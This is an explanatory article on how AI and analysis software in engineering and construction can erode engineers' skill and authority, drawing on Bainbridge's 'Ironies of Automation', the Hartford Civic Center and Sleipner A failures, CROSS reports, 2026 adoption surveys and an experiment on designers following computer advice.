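# Loss of Human Agency and Skill When AI Makes Decisions in Engineering and Construction

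## What do engineers and site workers decide, and what is AI taking over?

When artificial intelligence (AI) makes decisions in engineering and construction, the people who design, build and inspect structures may become less able to judge those decisions, or they may keep that ability but lose the power to act on it. Engineers have worried about versions of this since they first used computers for arithmetic. The worry has grown in the 2020s because newer software also proposes designs, compares drawings with building codes, forecasts delays, searches camera images for hazards and assigns workers to tasks.

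AI here means a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, so the term covers more than chatbots. *Mapping the AI Landscape in the Built Environment* (2026), the Built Environment Futures Assembly's study of the British construction and property professions, quotes this definition from the OECD. The study distinguishes generative AI, which can give different outputs for the same input and so is poorly suited to precise calculation, from analytical AI, which gives the consistent results that engineering calculations need.

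### One bridge, from design to inspection

An ordinary road bridge might be a concrete deck on steel girders, spanning thirty metres of river. The road authority that pays for it decides where it goes, what traffic it must carry and how much it may cost. A structural engineer then decides how it will stand up, without knowing everything that matters. The engineer has to judge all the ground under the foundations from a few boreholes, and nobody knows what lorries will be like in sixty years. The design code has rules for common cases, and the engineer has to decide whether this bridge is one of them.

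Engineering judgement is the ability to reach a defensible decision from incomplete information, including knowing when a calculated result cannot be right. For example, if a 30-metre girder rests freely on a support at each end and carries 20 kilonewtons per metre (the weight of about two tonnes), its bending moment, which measures how strongly the load bends it, is greatest at mid-span. The moment there equals wL²/8, where w is the load per metre and L is the span, so it is 20 × 30² / 8, or 2,250 kilonewton-metres. If the software gives 225, an engineer who knows the formula by heart sees at once that the decimal point has slipped.

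Now suppose that someone has wrongly entered the girder's ends in the software as rigidly clamped. The moment at mid-span falls to wL²/24, which is 750, and that figure does not look absurd. To catch the error, the engineer has to know how the real girder will sit on its bearings and remember that clamping the ends cuts the mid-span moment to a third.

In design, AI mainly generates options. The engineer sets limits on span, depth and cost, and the software produces many layouts or makes each steel member as light as the design code allows. RICS, the international body for surveyors, polled construction professionals worldwide in early 2026, and they expected AI to have its largest effect over the next five years on this "design optioneering" (Storey, Sawhney and Pitman, 2026). A professional still chooses the design, but only from the software's list, so nobody considers a scheme the software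 left out.

Before construction starts, a second engineer checks the design. In an independent check, this engineer reaches a result separately rather than just reading through the original. A public authority, or someone acting for it, also decides whether the design satisfies the rules. Code-checking software compares a digital model of the structure with the clauses of the code. This works well for clauses with numbers in them, such as the minimum thickness of concrete over a reinforcing bar, but badly for clauses that require "adequate" robustness, because somebody has to decide what is adequate. British respondents to the RICS survey named regulatory compliance as an area of future AI impact more than twice as often as respondents elsewhere. Storey and colleagues connect this with the extra paperwork that the Building Safety Act and other new rules have created.

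At the contractor, an estimator sets the price, a planner sets the order and length of the tasks, and a project manager decides which risks to accept and which subcontractors to trust. They draw on memories of other jobs, such as which supplier is always late or which river rises in March. Risk-scoring software replaces some of this memory with data. The company nPlan trains its models on more than 750,000 past project schedules and forecasts how long each activity will take, according to ITPro's *How tech is changing the construction industry*. The case for using nPlan's forecasts is planners' known tendency to be optimistic when they estimate their own risks.

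People on site make decisions every hour and write down few of them. The superintendent decides which crew does what, the crane operator decides whether the wind allows a lift, and a foreman inspects a trench after a night of rain and decides whether anyone goes into it. Workers and engineers on many sites also hold stop-work authority, the recognised right to halt work that seems dangerous. Some AI software now searches images from site cameras for hazards. Construction Owners' *Construction AI Adoption Doubles in 2026 as Smart Tools Transform Jobsites* (2026) reports that Bechtel, a large American contractor, uses AI to spot missing protective equipment. Other programs assign crews to tasks.

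After a bridge opens to traffic, an inspector examines it every year or two. They tap the concrete and listen for the hollow sound of separated layers, trace rust stains to their source, and give each main part of the bridge a condition rating, which in the United States runs from 0 to 9. Owners use the ratings to decide which bridges to repair and which to close. Image-analysis software can mark cracks in drone photographs and propose a rating, but it can't take the hollow sound into account unless someone records it.

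One product may do several of these jobs. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, a preprint on regulation, considers an integrated platform whose separate agents rate a bridge's condition, allocate crews and score subcontractors. It argues for governing each function rather than the product. The effects on people should also be assessed by function, because a platform may leave the inspector's work almost unchanged while taking over most of the superintendent's.

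### Advice, default and independent action

How much a person gives up also depends on how the software's output is used. In 1978 the American engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts without any human involvement. Three broad arrangements cover most of construction.

Software is advisory when a person has to act on its output before anything changes. For example, a planner can read a forecast that the foundations will finish three weeks late and leave the schedule as it is.

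Software decides by default when its output takes effect unless a person objects. For example, a crew-allocation program might send out the next day's assignments at six in the evening unless the superintendent changes them first. Doing nothing then counts as approval, even if the superintendent was too busy with a late concrete delivery to review the assignments.

Software acts alone when its output takes effect without a person approving it. A detection system that stops an excavator when someone walks behind it has to work this way because there is no time to ask for approval. Software can also act alone in office tasks, such as signing off the repair of a defect, although urgency is less of a reason to skip approval there.

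Construction professionals seem to trust AI more to advise than to decide. PlanRadar, which sells an AI-based construction platform, asked 2,330 of them how confident they were in AI performing 18 everyday project tasks, and scored the answers from −100 to +100. Khaleej Times' *AI in construction* (2026) reports an average of +43 for tasks in which AI prepares the work or advises and +20 for tasks in which it makes the decision. Seven in ten respondents gave doubts about accuracy, the need for human judgement, or both as reasons for low confidence. This vendor survey measured attitudes, and people who say they distrust a tool can still approve its output without checking it.

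"Human in the loop" describes any arrangement in which a person must review or approve a machine's output before it takes effect. The term covers an approver with ninety seconds to clear forty items as well as one with a day and a separate set of calculations, so it guarantees less oversight than it seems to. When nobody has time to question the machine's advice, that advice has much the same effect as a decision.

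### Losing the skill and losing the say

Human agency means a person's real power to understand, shape, refuse or stop a decision, which is different from the formal right to sign it. That power comes partly from skill and partly from position, and AI can weaken either.

Deskilling happens when people lose a skill they had because a machine now exercises it. Failure to acquire skill happens when newcomers never gain it because a machine does the work through which people used to learn. An engineer who has grown rusty may notice that a skill has faded and can refresh it, but a graduate who never sized a girder by hand has nothing to refresh and no earlier standard to compare with. The Built Environment Futures Assembly's study, which rests on a workshop and 13 interviews with senior figures, warns that drafting, basic analysis and routine problem-solving are the tasks AI speeds up most easily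 and also the ones that teach juniors judgement. One respondent to the RICS survey was already worried about newly qualified colleagues "implementing and blindly trusting" AI. These are the impressions of experienced people, and neither the interviews nor the survey measured what juniors can do.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation, or its lack of an alarm, without enough independent checking. The second case matters in construction because much of the AI used there works by raising alarms. If a hazard camera has flagged nothing all morning, a supervisor may assume the site is safe, even though the camera may have no view of the trench.

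Automation bias leads to over-reliance, which means following machine advice when it is wrong, as when an inspector walks past a crack because the software marked the photograph as clean. Under-reliance means rejecting machine advice when it is right, as when a planner throws out a correct forecast of delay because the job feels on track. Telling staff to be more suspicious of the software will not fix both problems, and may well reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance. Being able to tell good advice from bad in the particular case helps with both, and that takes engineering judgement.

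Workers can lose skill and authority separately. A superintendent, for example, may keep her skill but lose most of her power to refuse the program's decisions. She may know that the program has made a mistake by assigning the girder lift to a crew that has never worked over water. But the company requires head office to approve any change, and head office doesn't open until nine, two hours after the lift. Every override also counts against her in the monthly figures.

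The engineer who signs the drawings for the same bridge may reject any part of the design, and nobody would question it. But the software chose the girder sizes, and he could not explain why a flange is 25 millimetres thick and not 40. The law does not excuse this lack of understanding. The Construction Index's *Building confidence in AI* says "the computer told us to do it" will be no defence in court, and American licensing rules require an engineer to be in "responsible charge", with full knowledge of and control over the work.

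The two cases need different remedies. The superintendent already knows the answer and needs a stronger right of veto, not more training. The engineer needs training first, because a veto is no help to someone with no grounds for using it. Either loss may also lead to the other. People have little reason to keep forming objections that never change anything, and those who cannot form objections will not miss the right to make them.

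### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, is the classic account of how automation produces such losses. It concerns industrial process plants and aircraft cockpits rather than construction. Bainbridge describes a designer who considers human operators unreliable and wants to remove them from the system. The designer automates as much as possible, leaving the operator to do the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails.

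Those leftover tasks are hard. They come up rarely, usually when something has already gone wrong, and the operator has not been handling the process in the hours before. The routine work that kept the operator in practice has also disappeared. Bainbridge pointed out that physical skills decline without use, and that people recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often and see the results. An operator who was once experienced but has spent years monitoring may therefore be out of practice when an emergency comes. Monitoring is also difficult. Citing earlier research on vigilance, Bainbridge noted that even a motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it.

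If the owner installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no obvious standard for checking its decisions. The first people to supervise an automated plant learned the work by hand, so the plant relies partly on skills that their successors will not have. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the largest investment in training.

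Suppose software correctly sizes nine out of ten girders on a bridge and leaves the engineer the tenth, which meets its support at an awkward angle over soft ground. The argument is that the engineer would once have come to that girder having just sized nine ordinary ones, but now has to size it without that recent practice.

Bainbridge did not study structural engineers or building sites, and some parts of the argument apply to construction better than others. A designer at a desk has days to respond and colleagues to ask, so the sudden takeover that troubles pilots hardly arises there, though it does in a crane cab. The point about practice applies more easily, because it depends on how often people use a skill and not on how fast they must use it. But whether it holds also depends on how the time saved by automation is used. Engineers who spend it on difficult cases and independent checks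 could end up with more practice at what matters, but not if the firm uses it to take on twice as many bridges. Structural engineers have already handed over a large amount of routine work to finite element analysis, a computer method that divides a structure into many small pieces to estimate forces, stresses and movements. Some of the errors that followed can be used to test the argument in structural engineering.

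### How far adoption had gone by 2026

Bainbridge's argument applies only where software does the routine work. The surveys of 2026 differ on how often that happens, and they covered different people and different questions. RICS asked construction professionals about their organisations. The Associated General Contractors of America (AGC) and the software company Sage asked American contractors about theirs, and AGC published the results in *Dampened Expectations* (2026). That poll closed in mid-December 2025, according to Global Construction Review's *Sinking expectations*, so it describes the very start of the period.

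In Britain, the Federation of Master Builders (FMB) and the Chartered Institute of Building (CIOB) survey small and medium-sized firms twice a year. CIOB's *Builders embrace AI as pressures mount across construction* (2026) reports the results for January to June 2026. The previous survey drew 493 responses, according to CIOB's *State of Trade Survey*. *AI reshapes construction teams more often than it cuts jobs* (Loria, 2026) gives the North American figures from a survey of builders and developers by the consultancy Berkeley Research Group (BRG). *建設業のAI導入課題、「人材・知識の不足」が最多* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports on a survey of individual workers by Aipia, a Japanese seller of construction-management software.

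| Survey | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RICS (Storey and colleagues) | 1,883 construction professionals worldwide | What is your organisation's level of AI adoption on construction projects? | 39% early pilots; 19% regular use in specific processes; about 4% widespread or full use |
| AGC and Sage | 951 US construction firms | Does your firm use AI or plan to invest more in it? | 61% yes, up from 44% a year earlier |
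| FMB and CIOB | Small and medium-sized British building firms | Do you use AI more than a year ago? | 57% use it more; 22% do not use it at all |
| BRG (Loria) | North American builders and developers | Have you fully integrated AI? | 15% yes |
| Aipia (Mynavi News) | 834 construction workers in Japan, aged 25 to 60 | How do you use AI on site or in your company's work? | 10.7% actively; 22.7% for some tasks; 7.8% on trial; 38.4% not at present |

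Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the surveys measure and how they average the results. AGC's 61% includes firms that only have plans for AI. The British 57% measures increased use, so it includes a builder who went from one AI-drafted email a month to three. Storey and colleagues weight five world regions equally, regardless of how many replies came from each. The figures closest to routine use are much lower than the headline figures, at about 23% of organisations in the RICS survey and about a third of the Japanese workers.

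Most of that use is also not closely related to the decisions on the bridge. AGC found 45% of firms using AI for office and administrative work, 23% for estimating and 20% for design or preconstruction. In Japan, 31.6% used it to write documents and emails and 7.6% for estimates. Firms expect AI to become more involved in such decisions. In AGC's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), contractors expected the greatest impact within their own firms on estimating and bidding (67%), document and contract review (66%) and scheduling (62%). Physical machines seem to be spreading faster. The research firm BuiltWorlds found 79% of the contractors it surveyed using robots on site in 2026, up from 29% the year before, although 32% had only tested them, according to Contractor (2026).

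Staff numbers reveal little about changes in who makes decisions. Among BRG's North American respondents, 46% had changed team structures because of AI, 38% had retrained employees, 18% had added staff in some areas and 11% had cut them. More than two-thirds had invested at least $250,000 in AI over two years, though the return is unclear, according to the headline of BRG's *Construction Firms Are Investing Millions in AI* (2026). A reorganised team can keep all its members while the real choice of crew or girder moves from a person to a program. BRG's figures don't show how often this happened among the 46%.

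Rules for supervising the software lag behind its use. Loria reports that construction lagged other industries on policies for human oversight. Contractor's *Construction AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and Cybersecurity Controls* (2026) describes a survey by the law firm Jones Walker of 125 American construction executives who were using, piloting or exploring AI, of whom 47% had a written AI policy. Since March 2026, a RICS professional standard has made a named surveyor responsible for AI-assisted work. Storey and colleagues found that 26% of construction respondents did not know about the standard and 14% considered their organisation strongly or fully in line with it.

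Storey and colleagues also report that much of the technology reaches firms through subscriptions they already pay for, because the large software platforms have added AI features to them. A firm can therefore acquire the capability without deciding to buy it. An engineer may open the program she has used for ten years and find that it now proposes the girder sizes, although nobody at the firm has considered which of her decisions to hand over.

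## What happened when engineers came to depend on analysis software?

*Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004) dates the introduction of the finite element method to the mid-1950s, so engineers have had about seventy years to learn what happens when computers do their calculations. Investigators examined two famous failures from that period in detail, and a confidential reporting scheme has since collected many smaller ones. These records make it possible to separate mistakes in the software from mistakes in its use, and to ask whether lost skill contributed much to either.

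### What the program calculates and what the engineer chooses

The forces inside a curved or irregular structure follow equations that are usually too hard to solve directly, so engineers use finite element analysis to approximate the solution. The engineer divides a model of the structure into a mesh of small elements that meet at points called nodes. Each element has a stiffness, which is the force needed to deform it by a given amount. The program combines these stiffnesses into one large set of equations, Ku = f, where K is the stiffness of the whole structure, u is the unknown movements of the nodes, and f is the loads at the nodes. It solves for the movements, uses them to calculate how far each element has stretched or bent, and converts that into stress. Adding up the stresses across a wall or beam gives the forces used to calculate how much steel it needs.

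*The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a worked exercise from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, explains a limit of finite element analysis. Elements of the usual type still fit together after they move, but the stresses inside them balance the loads only roughly unless the mesh is fine.

The program solves the equations for whatever structure the engineer describes, and describing it involves several choices. The engineer decides how the supports hold the structure, for instance whether the ends of a beam can rotate, and which loads act on it and where. She sets the stiffness of each part and how firmly the parts join, which matters because stiffer parts carry more of the load. She chooses a mesh fine enough to capture forces that change quickly over a short distance. She also has to account for the order of construction, because the upper floors of a finished building can help carry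 the lower ones, but they are not yet there to support the wet concrete when a lower floor is poured.

### A beam with the wrong supports

A beam 8 metres long rests freely on a support at each end and carries 20 kilonewtons per metre. Its mid-span moment is 160 kilonewton-metres by wL²/8, the formula used for the bridge girder. If someone sets both ends to "fixed", the program calculates a mid-span moment of wL²/24, about 53. It also calculates a moment of wL²/12, about 107, that bends the beam the opposite way at each end.

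In a concrete beam, the designer would size the bottom bars at mid-span for a third of the true moment and put heavy bars in the top near the supports, where the real beam hardly bends. A steel beam with a uniform section would fare slightly better, because the designer would size it for the larger figure of 107, but that is still a third below the true moment.

An engineer who knows wL²/8 can see at once that the 53 is wrong. Comparing the loads with the support forces would miss the error, because each support carries half the total load, wL/2 or 80 kilonewtons, whether the ends are fixed or free to rotate. Comparing deflections would reveal it, because a beam with fixed ends sags only a fifth as far as one on simple supports.

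### The Hartford Civic Center roof, 1978

At 4:19 a.m. on 18 January 1978, the roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut fell 25 metres to the arena floor under heavy snow. Five thousand basketball fans had left a few hours earlier, and nobody was hurt. Martin and Delatte (2001) reconstruct the case in *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse*, drawing largely on the 1978 report by Lev Zetlin Associates (LZA), the engineering firm that investigated it for the city.

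The roof of the Hartford Civic Center was a space frame, a three-dimensional grid of steel bars, 91 by 110 metres, on four pylons. Its designers departed from normal practice in several ways to save money, and they relied on a computer analysis to show that the design was safe. Penn State's *Hartford Civic Center* reports that the computer model saved an estimated $500,000.

The model was simpler than the real roof. According to LZA, it included only the top and bottom layers and the main diagonals, with the roof's load applied only at the main joints. It left out the intermediate bars, which were meant to brace the top layer. A long thin bar in compression fails by buckling, or bowing sideways, and a brace at its middle makes it much harder to buckle. The design called for a brace every 4.57 metres, but the outer top bars had none between joints 9.14 metres apart. By Euler's formula, the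 load at which a slender bar buckles is inversely proportional to the square of its unbraced length, so doubling that length cuts the load to a quarter.

LZA calculated an overload of 852% in the outer top bars on the east and west faces. The engineers had also underestimated the frame's own weight, putting it at 0.86 kilonewtons per square metre instead of 1.10. On the night of the collapse, the roof was carrying a total of 3.2 to 3.5 kilonewtons per square metre, about half the 6.7 it should have been able to bear.

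LZA described a choice about what to include in the model, and nothing in the findings that Martin and Delatte quote suggests arithmetic errors in the program. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2020), however, wrote of inadequacies in the modelling software.

The engineers could also check the analysis against the frame's measured movement, which required no theory. While the frame was still on the ground, inspectors told them that some of the joints had moved too far. After jacks raised the frame into place, it sagged twice as much as the analysis predicted, and the engineers answered that such differences between theory and reality were normal. But sag is proportional to load in a linear analysis, so the underestimated weight could explain only about 28% more sag than predicted, not 100% more.

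People on site also noticed the sagging frame. It had sagged so much that the subcontractor fixing panels to the edge of the roof couldn't make them fit. The project manager told him to deal with the problem or take responsibility for the delay, so he cut and remade the supports. According to a newspaper story that Martin and Delatte cite second-hand, the ironworkers vowed never to enter the finished building. If the story is right, the people closest to the frame had good reason to object but lacked the power to get anyone to act on it.

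An outside engineer might have had that power. But the construction manager refused to pay for a structural engineer to inspect the work, and the city required an independent review of large private projects but not of a building it owned, according to Penn State.

Investigators disagreed about how the collapse began. Loomis, Loomis and colleagues thought it highly probable that the cross-shaped bars had twisted rather than bowed, a failure known as torsional buckling. A consultant for the architect's insurers blamed a faulty weld at the scoreboard, and the designers disputed LZA's findings. LZA believed that a complete model would have revealed the instability. But if the bars twisted first, adding the missing bars to the model might not have been enough, because somebody would also have had to think to check for twisting. Martin and Delatte wrote in 2001 that there was no sign that programs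 would soon predict failures their users had not foreseen.

### The Sleipner A platform, 1991

Sleipner A was a gas platform for the North Sea, designed to stand on a hollow concrete base 110 metres high. On 23 August 1991 its builder, Norwegian Contractors, was lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger when a wall cracked and water poured in. *Sleipner A GBS* (Lindberg) reports that all 22 people on board got off before it sank about 18 minutes later. *FAILURE OF AN OFFSHORE PLATFORM* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total loss at about $700 million.

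The base was a cluster of 24 cells. Where their walls met, they enclosed small triangular spaces called tricells, which were open at the top and filled with sea water. The drilling shaft beside the wall that failed was not full, so the water pushed hard on that wall from one side. The owner, Statoil, published its findings that October. Oil & Gas Journal's *STATOIL CITES DESIGN ERRORS IN SLEIPNER STRUCTURE LOSS* (1991) reports that the designers had divided the base into 23,000 finite elements and that, in the area of the failure, the analysis gave only 53% of the correct shear force, the force that tends to slide one slice of a wall past the next.

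An engineer could have found the correct shear by hand. The water presses evenly along the wall, so by symmetry each end takes half the load, wL/2, as in the 8-metre beam. The stiffness of the corners does not change this. NAFEMS uses a simplified wall with a span of 5 metres. Under 65 metres of sea water, roughly the depth at which the real wall failed, the pressure is about 650 kilonewtons per square metre. A strip of wall one metre high then carries 3,250 kilonewtons, and each end takes 1,625. With only 53% of the correct shear, the result of an analysis would be about 860 kilonewtons.

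NAFEMS traces the error to the shape of the elements. The shear stress that the program calculates at the centre of an element equals the average across the wall if the element is rectangular, but not if it is skewed. When NAFEMS repeated the analysis with elements distorted like those of the original mesh, the shear was about 48% wrong even at the centre. The mesh was also coarse, because the engineers had modelled the complete structure with the computing power of the time.

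The program rejected only very irregular elements, so it accepted these. In a later paper from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, Ivar (1997) recommended that commercial software automatically warn users about the risk of such errors and that teaching put more emphasis on basic structural mechanics.

The analysis was only part of what went wrong. The designers calculated the wall's strength with a method from the 1977 Norwegian concrete code, and Collins and colleagues found that such rules predicted failure under 120 metres of water. The wall needed to withstand 105 metres for a proper safety margin, but it failed at about 65. Where it failed, it had no stirrups, the steel links that resist shear, and the bars across the corner were too short. Continuing the stirrups upwards, or making the bars half a metre longer, would have let the wall withstand about 20 metres more, which would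 probably have saved the base that day but was still short of 105. Statoil's investigators concluded that the design would have been wrong even with the correct forces, because the joint required a separate detailed analysis.

The software also did work that no team could have done by hand, checking several thousand places on the base against several hundred combinations of load and picking out the critical ones for engineers to check manually. Because the calculated shear was too low and the calculated strength too high, the program never selected the ends of the tricell walls. The engineers checked the places it had selected and took the lack of a warning about the tricells as evidence that they were safe, an example of automation bias decades before AI was sold to structural engineers.

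Wackers, a technology scholar at Maastricht who interviewed several of the engineers, argues that there was "no error" at the time and that investigators constructed one afterwards. The team had filled in the sharp corners of the tricells to shorten the walls, and considered this a smart solution. The change cut the number of elements along each wall from six to four, which nobody expected to affect accuracy. When Veritec, an outside verifier, raised concerns about irregular elements, the team ordered a special review. The reviewers proposed corrections elsewhere, but the tricell elements stayed as they were. They were 13 and 26 degrees out of square. According to a standard handbook, results were generally good up to 45 degrees, and an earlier platform had used similar elements.

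Wackers explains well why nobody stopped the design, and usefully corrects the idea that the engineers simply trusted the computer's results. But the engineers could have calculated the shear by hand without the benefit of hindsight. The reviewers examined the original model in detail and debated whether its mesh was acceptable, but apparently none of them checked the result independently by calculating the shear another way. Statoil likewise found few independent evaluations of the results.

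After the sinking, fixing the software would have taken a long time, and the lost gas was worth perhaps $1 million a day. So the designers went back to the slide-rule methods used twenty years earlier for the first platforms of this type. By the time new computer results were ready, they had designed the whole replacement by hand and the contractor had built most of it.

This recovery is hard to explain if engineers had simply lost their skills. Enough people could still design a huge concrete structure by hand, and Hartford's engineers, working around 1970, had presumably also trained with slide rules. In both cases the skill existed, but nobody applied it to the part that failed. The two disasters therefore give little support to Bainbridge's argument that skills fade through disuse, and over-reliance explains them better. Inexperience may also have contributed at Sleipner, the first such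 platform for which Norwegian Contractors was itself responsible for the overall analysis.

### The same mistakes in ordinary buildings

Modelling errors also occur in buildings that never make the news. CROSS (Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures), a British scheme, collects confidential safety reports from professionals and publishes them without names. *What we're learning from CROSS*, by its head of operations (Livesey, 2025), describes report 886, on an unsafe flat slab, as one of several recent submissions about computer modelling.

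Building Engineer's *Unconservative design of flat slab* describes a large house in which a wall of concrete blocks stood on a concrete floor slab. Livesey explains that the designers modelled the wall as solid concrete to save time, so in the model it behaved like a beam a whole storey deep. Bending stiffness rises with the cube of depth, so a strip 2.5 metres deep, for example, is a thousand times as stiff as one of the same width that is 250 millimetres deep. The program therefore assigned much of the bending to the wall and very little to the slab. Real blockwork cannot carry that bending, and the slab ended up with about half the reinforcement it needed. The wall cracked, and the repair involved installing temporary props, removing ceilings and putting a heavy steel beam underneath.

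CROSS's expert panel pointed out that a very quick look at the stresses in the modelled wall would have shown they were wrong for masonry. The panel also found it disturbing that nobody in the office or on site had thought the slab looked odd with half its steel missing. Livesey adds that the designers had done no basic hand calculations and that nobody had reviewed the model independently.

Building Engineer's *Concern over construction sequence of concrete frame* describes a case, Report 1073, in which a designer's model ignored the order of construction. The designer analysed a multi-storey concrete building as if it were already complete and fully hardened. In the model, the upper floors helped to support the columns that stood on the first-floor slab, and the loads in those columns came out at about a third of the conventional figure. But about 80% of the load was the building's own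 weight, which would arrive before the upper floors were strong enough to help. A reviewer from another firm exposed the problem with a very simple load calculation, and the designer amended the design.

The blockwork mistake has since come up again in Building Engineer's *Further example of incorrect finite element modelling*, in which a reporter found masonry walls fully joined to the slabs in a model of a whole building. The reporter thought that many of the people who routinely create these models could not set such connections correctly. CROSS advised treating masonry walls only as loads in all but exceptional cases, and using the simplest model that is reasonably practicable.

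Sometimes the software itself is at fault. CROSS's *Incorrect steel section properties in structural analysis software* (2026) describes a report of a steel section with wrong data in a program's database. If such data overstate a beam's strength, an engineer can enter the supports and loads correctly and still choose a beam that is too weak. Calculating the bending moment by hand with wL²/8 would not reveal the error, because the moment in a simply supported beam does not depend on its section. The engineer would have to compare the section's properties with a published table, or repeat the design in a program with a separate database. CROSS's *Risks associated with using outdated design software* (2025) warns that old software may also give incorrect and unsafe results.

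The people who submitted reports 1073 and 1145 blamed inexperience and insufficient training. Their accounts fit a failure to acquire skill better than the Hartford and Sleipner cases do. But they inferred the designers' lack of skill from the errors they found, and nobody tested the designers' skill directly.

### Safer structures and unknown error rates

These cases cannot show how often dependence on software leads to error, because investigators study failures, not sound buildings. The general record is good. *As structural engineers, safety must be our highest priority* (Lawrence, 2023), written by a director of the engineering firm Arup, credits rigorous building codes with practically eliminating building collapses in most developed countries during the 20th century. Software lets engineers apply those codes to far more parts and loads than they could check by hand. Norwegian Contractors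 had also used finite element analysis on earlier platforms, and had lost none of the eleven that came before Sleipner A.

Lawrence also believes, based on confidential reports and legal claims, that design errors are increasing, and warns that software could erode engineers' intuitive feel for structures. Reports could rise because engineers are making more mistakes or because people are more willing to report them, and no one can calculate an error rate without knowing how many designs the reports were drawn from. CROSS has published more than a thousand reports in twenty years, and Livesey says the vast majority of structures are designed and built safely.

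However, the rarity of collapses is weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks. Engineers design buildings to withstand rare storms, snowfalls and earthquakes, so a flawed building may stand for many years before one occurs. Lawrence observes that an engineer could repeat one mistake throughout a career and still have an impressive list of completed buildings.

Safety margins also hide mistakes, and computers make those margins easier to trim. Martin and Delatte quote the engineer Henry Petroski, who argued in 1985 that designers working by hand generally accepted somewhat heavier structures than necessary, whereas a computer lets them make every part as light as the rules allow. On Sleipner A, the designers specified outer cell walls 490 millimetres thick instead of 500. A wrong support or a forgotten load does more damage in a structure with no spare strength, and AI that searches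 for the lightest acceptable design would make this problem worse.

### From analysis software to AI

NAFEMS could reproduce the Sleipner error a quarter of a century later because finite element analysis is traceable. Anyone who has the geometry, mesh, supports and loads can inspect them, change one assumption and rerun the analysis to see what difference it makes. If the 8-metre beam has the wrong supports, the engineer can find the setting, correct it and check other beams for the same mistake.

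That is often impossible with a learned model, an AI system that gets its behaviour from examples. Training adjusts a very large number of internal values until the outputs match the examples well, and those values do not generally correspond to a support, a load or a wall. Suppose the model proposes a beam that could resist only 53 kilonewton-metres. The engineer will not find a setting marked "fixed". The model may have learned from too many buildings with continuous beams, or it may have misread the drawing, and she has no easy way to tell which other beams have the same fault. Refining a mesh normally brings a finite element result closer to the solution of known equations, but running a learned model again offers no such assurance, and a generative model may simply produce a different beam.

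The risks depend on how a product uses AI. If the AI prepares the input for an ordinary finite element program, engineers can still trace the calculation, but the AI chooses the supports, connections and construction sequence. Such choices caused most of the trouble in the cases above. If a developer instead trains a model on thousands of finite element results to predict forces instantly, the model will reproduce any mistake those results share, such as treating block walls as concrete.

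Checks that start from the structure itself work equally well on AI output. The beam's moment is 160 kilonewton-metres whether the figure of 53 came from a model with incorrect supports or from a neural network, and a roof that sags twice as far as predicted needs an explanation in either case. But with a learned model, checking the answer may be the only check an engineer can make, whereas the reviewers at Sleipner could also examine and debate the skewed elements.

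## Do designers follow AI advice when it is wrong?

Unlike collapse investigations, experiments can measure how often engineers accept a wrong answer from a computer. Experimenters know which advice is wrong, so they can count how often people follow bad advice and how often they reject good advice. Few such experiments involve engineering design. In the closest ones, participants rejected good advice about as often as they accepted bad advice, or more often. This is surprising given how much the Sleipner engineers trusted their software.

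### Choosing between two engine brackets

A jet engine bracket supports the engine while crews handle it and stays attached in flight, so it should be stiff but light. General Electric once ran an open contest to redesign one for 3D printing. Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025) took the material for *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice* from a public set of 381 entries.

Participants compared the brackets two at a time. The screen showed 3D models they could rotate, pictures of how each bracket deformed under load, and a graph of its mass and maximum displacement. It also showed a suggestion, which the instructions described as the output of an optimisation model that might not always be right. In fact, the experimenters had simulated the model and controlled its mistakes.

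The experimenters also needed a rule for deciding which of two brackets was better. Suppose bracket A weighs 1.0 kilogram and moves 0.5 millimetres under load, while bracket B weighs 1.2 kilograms and moves 0.6. A beats B because it is both lighter and stiffer. Bracket C, at 0.8 kilograms and 0.7 millimetres, is lighter than A but less stiff, so neither beats the other. The experimenters put all the unbeaten brackets in a top layer, set them aside, and repeated the process with the rest until they had sorted all 381 into 21 layers. If two brackets were at least four layers apart, the one in the higher layer counted as better. If they were in the same layer, they counted as equally good and the suggestion was arbitrary.

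Each participant judged 30 pairs of brackets. The adviser recommended the better bracket in 15 pairs and the worse one in 6, and the other 9 pairs were ties. Excluding ties, it was right 71% of the time. Of the 90 participants, 82 were students and 5 were working professionals. All had taken at least one university course in structural or solid mechanics.

The first experiment had 33 participants. When one bracket was better, they followed the suggestion in a median 57% of cases, though always choosing the better bracket would have meant following it in 71%. They resisted bad advice well, choosing the better bracket 83% of the time when the adviser recommended the worse one, but they chose it only 73% of the time when the adviser recommended it. But when the two brackets were equally good, participants followed the arbitrary suggestion in a median 78% of cases, compared with the 50% expected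 by chance.

The second experiment, with 57 new participants, added printing time as a third objective. To explain the adviser's suggestion, about half of the participants were also shown a similar design that the model would have favoured. Participants with and without this example followed the adviser in a median 62% of the cases that had a better answer. In ties, arbitrary advice no longer swayed participants, and the two groups followed it in a median 45% and 44% of cases. The example made no measurable difference to their choices, and when asked whether it had helped, 15 people said yes and 14 said no.

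Nandy and colleagues interpret the agreement rates of 57% and 62% as under-reliance. That is partly right, but the median participant was correct about 76% of the time and the adviser 71%, so always following the adviser would have produced a slightly worse result. Someone who ignored the suggestions and picked the better bracket 76% of the time would still have agreed with the adviser by coincidence in about 61% of cases (0.76 × 15 + 0.24 × 6 is 12.8 out of 21), which is between the two observed rates. Nobody did the task without suggestions, so we cannot tell how many of these choices the adviser changed.

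The ties in the first experiment show that people were looking at the model's advice. One of the most accurate participants compared the two weights and the two deflections, and followed the model only when the result was too close to call. This is sensible, but it gives the model the most influence when its advice is least useful. A bridge designer might face the same situation when choosing between a shallow, heavy girder and a deep, light one that both satisfy the code. If she lets the software break the tie, its choice also determines how much room is left for floodwater under the bridge, which the road authority might have wanted to consider.

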